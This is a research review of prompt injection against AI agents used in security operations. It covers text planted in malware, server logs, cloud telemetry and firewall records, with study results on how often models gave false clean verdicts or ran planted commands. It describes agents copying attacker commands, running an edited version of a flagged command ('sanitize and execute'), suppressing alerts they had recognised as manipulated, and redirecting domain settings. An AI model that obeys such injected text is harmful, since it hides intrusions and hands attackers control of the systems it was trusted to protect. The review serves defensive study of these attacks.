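Some of this malware is dangerous even if it doesn't fool an AI analyst. MANTLEMAZE, for example, also exploits flawed drivers to disable security software from the operating system's kernel, according to Cadieux (2026) in the Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed*. Cadieux also says that the injected text has progressed from simple comments to "template spraying", a technique designed to trick particular models.

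Talos found the 84 samples by searching for injected text, so they do not show how common it is. The true number is probably higher, because a search finds only the kinds of text it covers. Such samples are still likely to be a tiny share of all malware, given how many files VirusTotal receives each day.

Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux repeats the figure without the word "best", which makes it sound like the rate for injected text in general. Fetterman's report is the full one, and the typical technique presumably succeeds less often than the best.

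The 35% is hard to interpret without knowing which models Talos tested, how it presented the samples, how many runs it made and what it counted as a favourable outcome. It also needs a baseline like the one Santos-Grueiro's clean versions provide, because models wrongly clear some malicious files even without injected text.

Talos's figure fits Santos-Grueiro's results, in which a few kinds of text seemed to work much better than the rest. The agreement is loose because Talos took its techniques from real malware and Santos-Grueiro used synthetic programs.

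Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker, because adding a comment takes almost no effort. A rate of 35% would be far too high for a security team if nobody checked the agent's verdicts.

### Is injected text always detectable?

Fetterman claims that injected text must be in plaintext, readable without decoding, and is "therefore always detectable". This is partly right. A model can't respond to text it can't interpret, so an author who disguises an injected sentence too well also hides it from the model. This gives defenders an advantage. Koi caught the fake ESLint add-on through a readable injected sentence.

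Injected text is not always detectable in the original file, because text that is plain when the model reads it may not be readable there. Malware authors routinely encrypt their strings, as Skynet's author did with most of them, and analysis tools may recover the contents later. In G DATA's lab test, the web address the analyst wanted was not readable until the shellcode ran, so a search of the original file would have missed it. Defenders therefore also need to search the tools' output just before it goes to the model.

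A search also has to look for the right thing. Cadieux advises teams to flag commands addressed to analysis systems. That would suit the text in FRUITSHELL and Skynet, but many of the other cases look quite different:

- Gaslight's messages resemble routine errors from the agent's own software.
- UAC-0099's comment asks for help with a weapon and need not mention malware analysis at all.
- The flooding package repeats a harmless phrase.

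Many legitimate programs now contain prompts because they use AI themselves, so a search for text written for a model will produce false alarms. Filters for injected strings involve the same trade-off between catching injections and flagging harmless prompts.

On June 23, 2026, a month after someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal, none of the service's static engines detected it. These engines examine files without running them, and they could have found all 38 fake messages in the file. Apple's built-in protection did recognise the sample, but only by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes.

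A search that finds nothing therefore does not show that the file contains no injected text.

### When the agent returns no analysis

Fixed code that blocks unsafe actions, as in Santos-Grueiro's holdout, does not help when a model refuses to analyze malware, because the agent calls no dangerous tool and breaks no rule. Limiting an agent's tools reduces the harm it can do, but the malware still goes unexamined. Neither measure supplies the missing findings when an agent stops because it concludes that its memory has run out, or when it never reaches the malicious code.

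When a model refuses to analyze a package, the outcome depends on the software around the model. A scanner that blocks a package only when the model's answer contains a warning will let this one through, because a refusal contains no warning. Zscaler warns that any system which treats "no finding" or "refused to analyze" as clean has this blind spot. The engineers who built such a system may simply not have planned for refusals.

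Zscaler, Cohen and BugsToday all say that a refusal should trigger further examination and never count as a clean result. Cohen recommends sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. The same rule should cover a run that crashes or ends early, whatever reason the agent gives. The software that runs the agent can check whether the disk is full or the session has expired, instead of relying on the agent's report.

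Partial analyses are harder to catch than outright refusals. ESET warns that a system could truncate unusual or awkwardly built files, or read only some of their contents. The model might then write a confident report based only on the part it received. Deterministic code can help by recording how much of the file went to the model and marking the result as incomplete if anything is missing.

Escalating to a person takes time, which attackers can exploit. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, another Talos newsletter, points out that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that waiting for a person may give an attacker time to finish. ESET similarly warns that attackers could cause delays by steering agents towards steps that need human review. SOCs are already short of people, so sending every refusal to a person could create a long queue that attackers can lengthen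 at will.

Cohen's results suggest that trying a different model is a quicker first step, since ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all completed the analysis that Claude's filter blocked. A second model might also refuse, or it might finish and get the answer wrong, so the first refusal should still count as a warning even if the second model finds nothing malicious.

Bianco argues instead that security teams should set their own limits on what an agent may discuss and lift particular safeguards when authorised. Cohen's test supports part of this, because the models could analyse the malware and only the filters stopped them. But, as Cohen says, a company would not want its public chatbot to guide a stranger through live malware, and it may not be able to tell that stranger from a professional analyst. Removing the filters would also do nothing about injected instructions to give a clean verdict.

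A model's refusal to analyze a file does not prove that someone planted text to cause it, because ordinary malware contains plenty of material that might trigger a safety filter. Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, and Bianco reports that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. A refusal should raise the file's priority, but an analyst still has to look for the cause.

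Conventional detection should keep running alongside the model, because injected text has no effect on a program that does not interpret language. Several ordinary signs made Cohen's sample suspicious. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which are descriptions that other programmers' tools read, but it ran code as soon as someone installed it. It also decoded and executed a large disguised string, and it relied on Bun, a program for running JavaScript that such a package does not need. A simple rule can check for each of these signs whether or not the model replies. Such rules can also miss malware, as static engines did with Gaslight, so someone still needs to examine any file that triggers no rule and gets no answer from the model.

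## Logs and network records that mislead an agent's conclusions

Planting text in a log is easier than planting it in malware, because the attacker does not have to write the malware first. Any publicly accessible server logs what strangers send it, even when a request fails, and an agent that reads the log also reads whatever they wrote.

### How an outsider's words get into a log

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates three ordinary ways an attacker can put text into the logs that a security operations center (SOC) collects and searches in its security information and event management system (SIEM). A web server logs the page each visitor requests and the *user agent*, a label that a browser or other program uses to identify itself. The visitor's software writes both. A server that accepts remote logins also logs the username from each failed attempt.

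Windows also logs the usernames from failed logins. The documentation gave a limit of 20 characters, which would leave little room for a message. LevelBlue's tester sent 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, and Windows logged all 240. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix.

None of these routes requires a password or a flaw in the server. An older version of the problem is well known. OWASP's *Log Injection*, a 2019 page from a web-security foundation, warns that attackers can forge log entries if a program logs unchecked input.

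Most log records mix fields that the recording system writes with fields that an outsider can write:

| Record | Written by the recording system | Open to an outsider's words |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | Time, source address, status code, byte count | Path requested, user agent, submitted data |
| Domain lookup | Time, address of the machine that asked | Domain name looked up |
| Incoming mail | Time, connecting address | Greeting in which the sending server names itself, message headers |
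| Failed login | Time, source address, reason for failure | Username and, on Windows, domain |

An outsider can choose the domain name in a lookup by putting a link in an email or through malware already running on a machine. This is the least obvious case because the request usually comes from inside the network.

An attacker can also influence the system-written fields, for example by connecting through someone else's computer or sending more data. But they can't put a sentence in these fields, which hold only times, addresses, numbers and fixed codes.

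Cloud logs also contain both fields that the cloud provider derives and fields that the client supplies, such as the names of stored files. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders who touch decoy resources in a cloud account, and its design separates the two kinds of fields.

An agent's summary can misreport a field that the log records correctly. In all three LevelBlue demonstrations, the log contained the true source address, but the summary gave a false one chosen by the attacker. In the third, the summary also wrongly placed a failed login on a workstation in the payroll department, which could have sent an analyst to investigate the wrong machine. Each demonstration shows a single response from an unnamed model, so they prove that the attack is possible but not how often it works. Software could prevent this particular error by copying times and addresses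 from the log into the report.

### Why analysts need the attacker's words

Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a blog post by a security researcher building a log-reading agent, explains that showing the agent only system-written fields would not work as a defense, because the fields an outsider can write also reveal many attacks. An SQL injection attempt is usually visible in the requested path or the submitted data. When malware smuggles data out through domain lookups, the data is in the domain names. Without these fields, an agent could see that an address had sent a burst of requests, but not what the sender was trying to do.

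The evidence and the injected text may share a field. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. The logging system will store both because it is designed to record suspicious requests.

### How often injected text changed the verdict on a log entry

Pandey and Bhujang measured how text injected into logs affects GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, using the fields and attack types of two public datasets. They then injected text into one field of each malicious entry, using fields whose content comes from outsiders. They assumed an attacker who can send traffic to the organisation's public servers and knows that a model reads the logs, but has no account and has not seen the prompt.

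The model did one of three jobs, each with its own definition of a successful attack:

- **Classification:** the model labelled a malicious entry benign.
- **Summary:** the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack, or gave a benign final judgement that the entry contradicted.
- **Advice on a response:** the model recommended no action or explicitly discouraged escalation.

Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of text, two of which hardly worked. A bare order to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. An order made to look encoded always failed, but this is weak evidence about real encoding because the text was still readable. The other two kinds were false claims to speak for the security team and imitations of the log's structure or an analyst's notes.

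The study compared four set-ups. The first had no defence and gave the model the fields as plain text. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed set of permitted answers.

| Task and kind of text | No defence | Tags and warning | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed answers |
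|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all tasks and all four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

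Summaries were the easiest to mislead. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because a summary leaves more to the model, which has to decide what matters, what to omit and how to express doubt. They counted no explicit benign labels in the undefended summaries behind the 96% figure, so software that looked only for such a label would have missed nearly all of the successful attacks. (The one example they print does describe the entry as classified benign, which is hard to square with a count of zero.)

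Fixed answers had the lowest average attack success rate, but mainly because they stopped bare orders, which seldom worked even without a defence. Against the two effective kinds of text, fixed answers and the keyword filter performed nearly the same, leaving average success rates of 23.5% and 22.5%. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together. Restricting the model to fixed answers also does not stop the injected text from influencing its judgement before it answers.

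The study did not test the same malicious entries without injected text, so the model could have made some of the mistakes anyway. Classification probably had few such mistakes, because the model never labelled a malicious entry benign when the injected text was a bare command or looked encoded. However, the strange text may have made the model more suspicious than it would have been of the same entry without it.

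Results of this kind go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that bare orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the actual rate was zero. GPT-4o mini is now old too, so the study is better evidence about which tasks and kinds of text are risky than about the success rate against a current model.

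### Why a later study found much higher rates

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (July 2026) tested three production models, which their abstract does not name, on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the output. They reported that attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average without defences, and up to 88.2%.

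Part of the gap between 83.4% and 26.6% comes from averaging. Half of the combinations in Pandey and Bhujang's average used text that hardly worked. Without those combinations, their undefended average rises to about 50%. Their worst case, 96%, is higher than any figure in the July abstract.

The two studies also counted different things. Pandey and Bhujang tested only injections meant to make a real attack look harmless, while Karanjai and colleagues included goals that may be easier, such as creating a false alarm. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) found that false alarms were much easier to cause when GPT-4o sorted messages for a forensic investigation. They made 9,000 versions of 300 clean messages by injecting text. The injected text made GPT-4o classify normal messages as suspicious in 54.1% of cases, but suspicious messages as normal in only 8.5%.

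The models, the wording of the injected text and the scoring rules probably account for some of the rest of the gap. Karanjai and colleagues don't define success for each goal in their abstract, so the contribution of each factor can't be measured precisely. Neither baseline is a good estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

The defence results also differ. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a more cautious prompt and output checks, which left an attack success rate of 8.4%. They call this a 90.4% reduction, but it would be 89.9% from the 83.4% average and 90.5% from the 88.2% maximum, so they may have measured it from a rate near the maximum. Pandey and Bhujang's best average is a reduction of only 56%, but they did not combine as many defences.

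Karanjai and colleagues also split injected text across several log entries, and this succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter that checks each entry separately can miss the text because no entry contains all of it, but the model receives the entries together and can still reconstruct the message.

Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat the evidence as untrusted data, which cut the overall attack success rate from 31.3% to 0.6% without reducing accuracy on clean messages. A similar warning in Pandey and Bhujang's study cut the rate only from 26.6% to 17.3%. Kim and colleagues used a larger model and asked for structured labels rather than summaries, and either could explain the difference. Their result is encouraging, but it covers one model and one set of synthetic messages, and a warning that stops one collection of injected text may fail against text written to get around it.

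### Small batches of logs were the most vulnerable

Pandey and Bhujang's model read one log entry at a time, but analysts usually ask about many at once. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether the number of entries matters. Its system searched a collection of logs for entries relevant to the analyst's question, then gave only those to a model to summarise. The injected text was in the user agent of a web request and was meant to make the summary direct the analyst to an email address controlled by the attacker.

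The test covered five small open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Each ran 50 times in each of nine conditions, for 2,250 runs in total. The attack succeeded in 362 of them, or 16.1%, but the average hides enormous variation:

| Logs in the collection | One log with injected text | Several such logs | One log worded to match the analyst's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
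| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the conditions with no successful injections did not test whether the models would resist the injected text, because the search never retrieved it. In the other two, the text reached the models every time and the injection still failed. The surrounding logs may have diluted the text, as Emerging Evaluations Project suggests.

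The pattern is hard to interpret. Repeating the injected text made it less effective among 10 logs but more effective among 50, and the increase came mostly from one model, Mistral 7B, which failed in 44% of those runs. Every run used the same instructions and question, so 50 runs of one model in one condition are much more like repeats of one test than 50 different tests. A different question or a differently worded injection could change the results a lot.

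The danger of small batches is still plausible, and it matters in practice because investigators narrow their searches to a few relevant events and small organisations may not have many logs. An attacker can also deliberately create events that the analyst will search for, such as an attempted break-in.

Failure rates also differed widely between models, averaging 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini and 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A model can resist injected instructions simply because it is bad at following instructions, and the test did not measure how useful the summaries were, so the lower rate does not make Phi the better choice for a SOC.

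### The analyst's own question affects the result

*The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) tested agents that examine a computer after a suspected break-in. The agents used Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many machines, to look through scheduled tasks, which are programs that Windows runs at set times. One task contained text meant to make the agents report that they had found no threat. Nakajima asked for the analysis in four ways and ran each request 50 times on each of four models, for 800 trials.

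The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the request set out the steps and required an answer in an exact structured format, the attack succeeded 12% of the time on gpt-oss-120B and never on the other three models. With the other requests, which asked for something shorter or more casual, it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on Qwen3-235B, 34% to 96% on gpt-oss-120B, and 0% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most resistant model.

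Nakajima credits the strict format and the fixed objectives. The test can't separate their effects, because the structured request also told the model which signs of trouble to look for. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that the instructions may have helped more than the format, since false claims of authority still succeeded in a third of their classifications despite the fixed answers. Either way, a hurried analyst will probably type something closer to the casual version.

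### A convincing report can contain the wrong verdict

False alarms may be easier to cause, but they at least prompt someone to look. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Wilson argues that teams should watch first for alerts that an agent closes silently. Wilson built a triage agent and changed one piece of evidence per trial. A single field under an attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning remained coherent, which makes the mistake look like sound analysis. The poster's abstract gives no rates.

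Wolf Solutions ran 18 log events through small local models, mostly ones trained for security work. Eight of the events contained injected text. Several models described the attack correctly but rated it as only informational. One model's summary mentioned that a domain name contained instructions to suppress the alert, but the model suppressed the alert anyway.

Later tests on Wolf Solutions' blog suggest that its conclusion, that the ability to follow instructions and the vulnerability to injected ones are the same thing, is too strong. Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer model, could follow instructions well, yet it flagged four of the eight injections as threats, more than any other model tested. The test can't settle the question, because it used only eight injections and answers sometimes changed between identical runs. It does show that a model can notice injected text and still not take it into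 account in its verdict.

Defences that look for instructions can miss a plain false claim in logs or malware, though such claims do not always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. By contrast, false claims of authority had a 68% success rate against Pandey and Bhujang's classifier. The difference suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task and the model.

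Breitinger and colleagues count an attack as successful if it misleads the model's conclusion, unless the model's output includes a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. This standard is sensible because people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work, and a general reminder that the summary may contain mistakes would not help an analyst find the error.

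### Evidence from real products

Nearly all of these measurements come from systems that researchers built for testing. In *Read Between The Logs*, Matan (2025), a researcher at the security company Tenable, found the same weakness in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Matan put text in the user agent of a web request to a victim's cloud service. When someone used a button that asks Gemini to explain a log entry, the product inserted the entry into an automatic prompt and the injected text took effect. The attacker needed no access to the victim's account, but someone had to ask about that particular entry.

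In a production system, text may pass through several steps that can truncate, reformat or drop it before a model reads it. For *Poisoning the SOC*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a production SIEM, then tested which of them could steer the agents that read it. The poster's abstract only outlines the method and gives no success rates, so readers cannot yet tell from it whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low for a real SOC.

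Some agents can also run commands after reading a log, in which case a false conclusion may be only the start of the damage.

### Packet captures and traced network events

A packet capture records network traffic itself, while a log is a program's account of what happened. A capture can contain everything the remote party sent, including whole web pages, so it may give an attacker much more room for text than a log does. No published study appears to have measured how often injected text in a packet capture changes a model's conclusion. Existing measurements cover logs, stored messages and records from examined computers, so applying their results to captures is an inference.

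It is reasonable to infer that text injected into server logs could also reach some agents that read network traffic. A user agent is part of the web request before the server logs it, so an agent reading an unencrypted capture could see the same words. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes a group of agents that write intrusion detection rules, and its prompt includes the content of the attack traffic directly. The system in *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) turns packets into a list of events with times, addresses and domain names, and adds web requests and responses it has decrypted, which would also give the model text from outside.

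Other systems give the model very little readable text. In *MalRAG* (2025), the prompt contains the traffic's content in hexadecimal, which writes bytes as digits and letters, along with lists of packet lengths and arrival times. A capable model may be able to decode the hexadecimal, but the results for plain log entries may well not apply here. Encryption also hides most of the content unless the investigator can decrypt it.

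In the closest demonstration, Nakajima put text in the headers of a web server's response. An agent investigating a suspicious connection read the headers and then failed to report the connection. Nakajima did not measure how often this worked, because the 800 trials all used scheduled tasks. Snyk's *protocol-reverse-engineering* (2026), an automated security audit, gives a medium-risk warning about a set of agent instructions for reading captured traffic, because outsiders can write some of that traffic. The warning is about the design, and the audit did not test an attack.

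Traced network events have a similar gap. Santos-Grueiro discusses traced program events in general, but the experiments used material from program files.

A test on network captures would need matching versions without the injected text, like the clean programs in RARE-Bench, to account for mistakes that models make without any injection. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) warns that a model can identify a protocol correctly and still confuse an attempted connection with an established one, or infer malicious intent from too little evidence. *NetAgent* (2026) reports that a model could not reliably recognise beaconing, the regular check-ins that malware makes with its operator, in raw traffic from a banking trojan.

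*Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes, but does not run, a test for cloud logs that would also suit network captures well. The test would check separately whether the agent's report quotes the injected text, whether the model acts on the text and whether the text triggers an unintended tool call. A good agent should quote the text without acting on it or making an unintended tool call.

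## Logs and alerts that lead an agent to act

When an agent that reads logs can also run commands, change firewall rules or isolate machines, text injected into a log can do harm before anyone reads the agent's report. A false verdict, by contrast, does harm only if someone relies on it. The harm from an agent's actions can also be harder to reverse than a wrongly closed alert, which an analyst can reopen. For example, nobody can recall a password once a command has sent it to an attacker.

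False alarms also become more serious when an agent can act on them. Kim and colleagues found them much easier to cause than missed threats. A false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time, but an agent with permission to isolate machines might respond by disconnecting a healthy server. Researchers have concentrated on getting agents to run commands, and no published study appears to have measured how often an attacker could cause an outage this way.

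### From an outsider's request to a privileged action

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attack needs no password or inside knowledge. It can work wherever an organisation uses such an agent, runs a publicly accessible service, such as a website, and stores part of what visitors send in its telemetry.

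An attacker sends a request that the server refuses, but the server logs some of the request's text. Later, an agent investigates, reads the log entry and chooses a fix based on it. The agent then calls a tool to make the change. The tool checks the agent's permissions and allows the change, although it would have refused the attacker.

The agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. The server should log the error, and the tool should accept commands from the agent, so each check gives the correct result, but none of them covers what led the agent to issue the command.

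An outsider may also influence when the agent starts work. Some agents start when an alert fires, some when they receive a support ticket or an engineer's question, and others on a schedule. A burst of failed requests can set off an alert, so an outsider can use the same requests to plant text in the logs and to start the agent that reads them.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured how often agents that debug cloud systems run commands they find in the logs. Shah works at Amazon but did this research independently. The benchmark has 42 payloads stored in real Amazon cloud resources:

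| Category | With an injected command | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|
| Application logs | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports | 6 | 2 |
| Output from automated software builds | 6 | 2 |
| Logs from small on-demand programs | 4 | 2 |
| Records of account activity | 3 | 0 |

The agent could read these records and had two tools for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing actually ran.

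Shah gave each model three prompts. The *active* prompt said that the model could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The *passive* prompt added an instruction to report findings without carrying out any fixes. The *encouraged* prompt told the model to carry out any fix it identified. Shah tested each model on each of the 32 injected payloads five times under each prompt, for a total of 160 trials per model and prompt.

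| Model | Ran the exact planted command (active) | Ran any dangerous command (active) | Ran a dangerous command on harmless controls (active) | Ran the exact planted command (passive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
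| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet never copied a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the trials with injected text and in none of the control trials, so the injected text seems to have influenced it. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often in the control trials, so most of its 15.6% rate may have little to do with the attack. The comparison with the controls is rough because there were only ten of them, and they were not matched copies of the attacked records. Some described repairs that had already been completed, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of its control trials, which would make it a risky choice for this job even without an attack.

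Six of the payloads tried to make the agent run an attacker's program (remote code execution). Under the active prompt, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials, GPT-4o complied in 22, and neither Claude model complied in any. The encouraged prompt raised the count for most of the other models but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19, so a prompt's effect is hard to predict without testing.

Telling the agent not to carry out fixes worked very well for seven of the eight models. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, because the prompt left its tools in place and relied on the model to obey. The instruction also prevents the automatic repairs that many organisations want.

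Blatant attacks were easier to resist than ones that looked like routine operations. GPT-4o resisted one openly worded override in all five trials, but ran a planted command in all five when the text was presented as a standard company procedure. Devstral also ran a command in all five trials, giving an account extra permissions. Its stated reason was that "the resolution is documented in the logs". This is authority confusion in Santos-Grueiro's sense, because the model treated a sentence in a log as if the organisation had approved it.

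The percentages are for Shah's 32 texts, and other texts could produce very different results. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 0% reaches only 2.3%, but that calculation treats all 160 trials as independent, when they were five repeats of each text. Shah also used unvalidated patterns to identify dangerous commands. The agent's tools accepted any command, while many agents in use have more restricted tools, which would limit the damage.

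### Removing the suspicious part and running the rest

In one LogJack trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious. The command would have changed a setting in a production system and included an address for sending data to the attacker. Gemini removed the address and issued the rest of the command, which would still have changed the setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute".

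Gemini apparently treated the address as the whole attack, but the remaining change came from the same stranger and had no more authority once the address was removed. Evidence that an attacker wrote part of a field is a good reason to distrust all of it.

Shah does not say how often this happened. The main measure counts only exact copies of the planted command, so it would not include these cases. Gemini's rate for any dangerous command was 34 percentage points higher than its rate for exact copies, and edited commands may account for some of that gap.

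Shah argues more generally that detecting an attack does not prevent a model from acting on it. Sonnet detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31. These totals alone do not prove the point, because they add up to less than 160 and could come from entirely separate trials. The Gemini case is better evidence because the detection and the command occurred together. Similarly, a model in Wolf Solutions' test described an instruction to suppress an alert and then suppressed the alert.

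### A false diagnosis can work without an order

LogJack's texts contained commands, but Pasquini and colleagues found that an attacker can get an agent to make a harmful repair without giving it an order. The text they injected into the telemetry gave a false explanation for system errors and a repair that seemed to follow from it. It therefore appeared to supply the cause and remedy that the agent was supposed to find.

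The errors were real, because the researchers had caused them with their own failed requests. An agent that checked for a problem would therefore find one. Its mistake was to accept an outsider's explanation of what caused the errors. This is evidence confusion, but the agent changes the system as well as writing a wrong report.

The researchers tested the attack on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for agents that manage IT systems: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs:

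- add a malicious source of software packages
- replace a program with an older version that has known security flaws
- weaken a security setting

They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and reset the system before each trial. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the trials.

| Condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking service | 82% |
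| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |

(The researchers also list 13 failed runs for the hotel service, which would make its rate 78% rather than 82%.)

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. Another model, o4-mini, judged this, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 of its judgements by hand. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents chose the harmful repair. A fully automatic system would then carry out that repair, while in other systems an engineer would see it first.

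An engineer might not notice that the agent's diagnosis is false. In one example, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the false explanation. The attacker had not supplied that detail, and it was correct, which made the diagnosis look well researched. Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether engineers would approve repairs based on such a diagnosis, but a person who checks only the technical details could easily find them all accurate.

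The researchers tested ten ordinary injection phrases from public sources. They attached the same kind of harmful repair to each phrase and tried it three times in the setting where the agent had been easiest to fool. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half the runs. Pandey and Bhujang similarly found that bare orders rarely changed their model's reading of a log. A test that uses only well-known phrases can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

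The hotel service was harder to attack because outsiders could insert text into its telemetry only through web addresses. The system garbled this text when it encoded the addresses, and the agent often ignored it. The online shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so its agent was less likely to come across the injected text.

The attack also worked without an alert. In a smaller test, the agent checked for problems on a schedule. The researchers used Flash with GPT-4.1, the agent design and model that had resisted the attack best, and the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

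All of these systems were isolated copies, and both models are now old. GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o, so a current model might do better still, but no results for one are available. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on agents in security operations centres too, because those agents read similar telemetry. That seems likely, although a security agent has more reason to suspect an attacker than an agent repairing a website. The researchers also built a sanitiser that replaces outsiders' words in telemetry with neutral labels, and it stopped every attack in their tests.

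### Why injection filters missed the text

Many companies sell filters that scan a model's input for injected instructions. Both studies tested some of them, and the results were poor:

| Filter | Study | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | Shah | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open classifier | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
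| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
| DataSentinel, a research system | Pasquini and colleagues | 15% |

Amazon's filter does not examine tool output, so it had no chance to detect the text in Shah's test.

The filters detected Shah's texts when they appeared without the surrounding log entries. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the same words look like normal operations. Pasquini and colleagues' text was probably also harder to detect because it read like a technical diagnosis and did not tell the model to abandon its task.

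A more sensitive filter would also catch genuine advice, because real error messages often recommend a fix.

### A forensic agent with too many privileges

The 800 trials in Nakajima's study measured only whether injected text could hide evidence. Nakajima demonstrated two other outcomes at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. In one, the agent reported a legitimate Microsoft update task as malicious and made up reasons for its suspicion. In the other, the agent used its forensic tools on the attacker's behalf.

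The attacker in this study already controls one Windows machine, as is normal when an investigator is called in. The agent examines that machine through Velociraptor, which can also run commands on the computers connected to it. The agent can therefore encounter the attacker's text while holding privileges across the network.

Nakajima showed three ways an attacker could exploit this. The agent started a program that gave the attacker remote control of the Windows machine with Velociraptor's elevated privileges. It ran commands on a connected Linux machine, which let the attacker spread. It also sent sensitive data to the attacker by misusing a Velociraptor feature that sends data to an outside AI service.

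These were demonstrations in an isolated laboratory, and Nakajima gives no success rates for them. The published rates for hiding evidence do not apply here, since it may be easier to get a model to omit a finding than to run a program.

Limiting the agent's privileges protected against the most serious outcome. The agent had administrator access in the demonstrations, but Nakajima says that Velociraptor's more limited investigator role is usually enough for forensic work. That role blocks the features the attacks relied on, but it does not stop the agent from hiding evidence or flagging a harmless program as malicious.

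### Requests that a firewall had already blocked

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, researchers from Tenet Security demonstrated an attack they call GhostJacking. Tenet is a start-up that sells protection against rogue AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes demonstrations on Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

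Cloudflare filters traffic before it reaches a website. In the demonstration, its firewall blocked a suspicious request and logged its text word for word. An analyst then asked an agent to review the request. The agent mistook the attacker's text for a genuine finding and changed the organisation's domain settings, which tell browsers and mail servers where to send traffic. The new settings would send traffic to the attacker, and the agent reported the problem as resolved.

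The firewall correctly blocked the request, which protected the website but also created the log entry that misled the agent. Analysts might reasonably assume that a blocked attack is over, and so treat its log entry as safe to give to an agent.

The agent could redirect the traffic only because it had permission both to read the logs and to change the settings. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the demonstration used the Cursor coding agent with a separate connection for each task. With only the log connection, the agent could have reported a false finding but not redirected the traffic.

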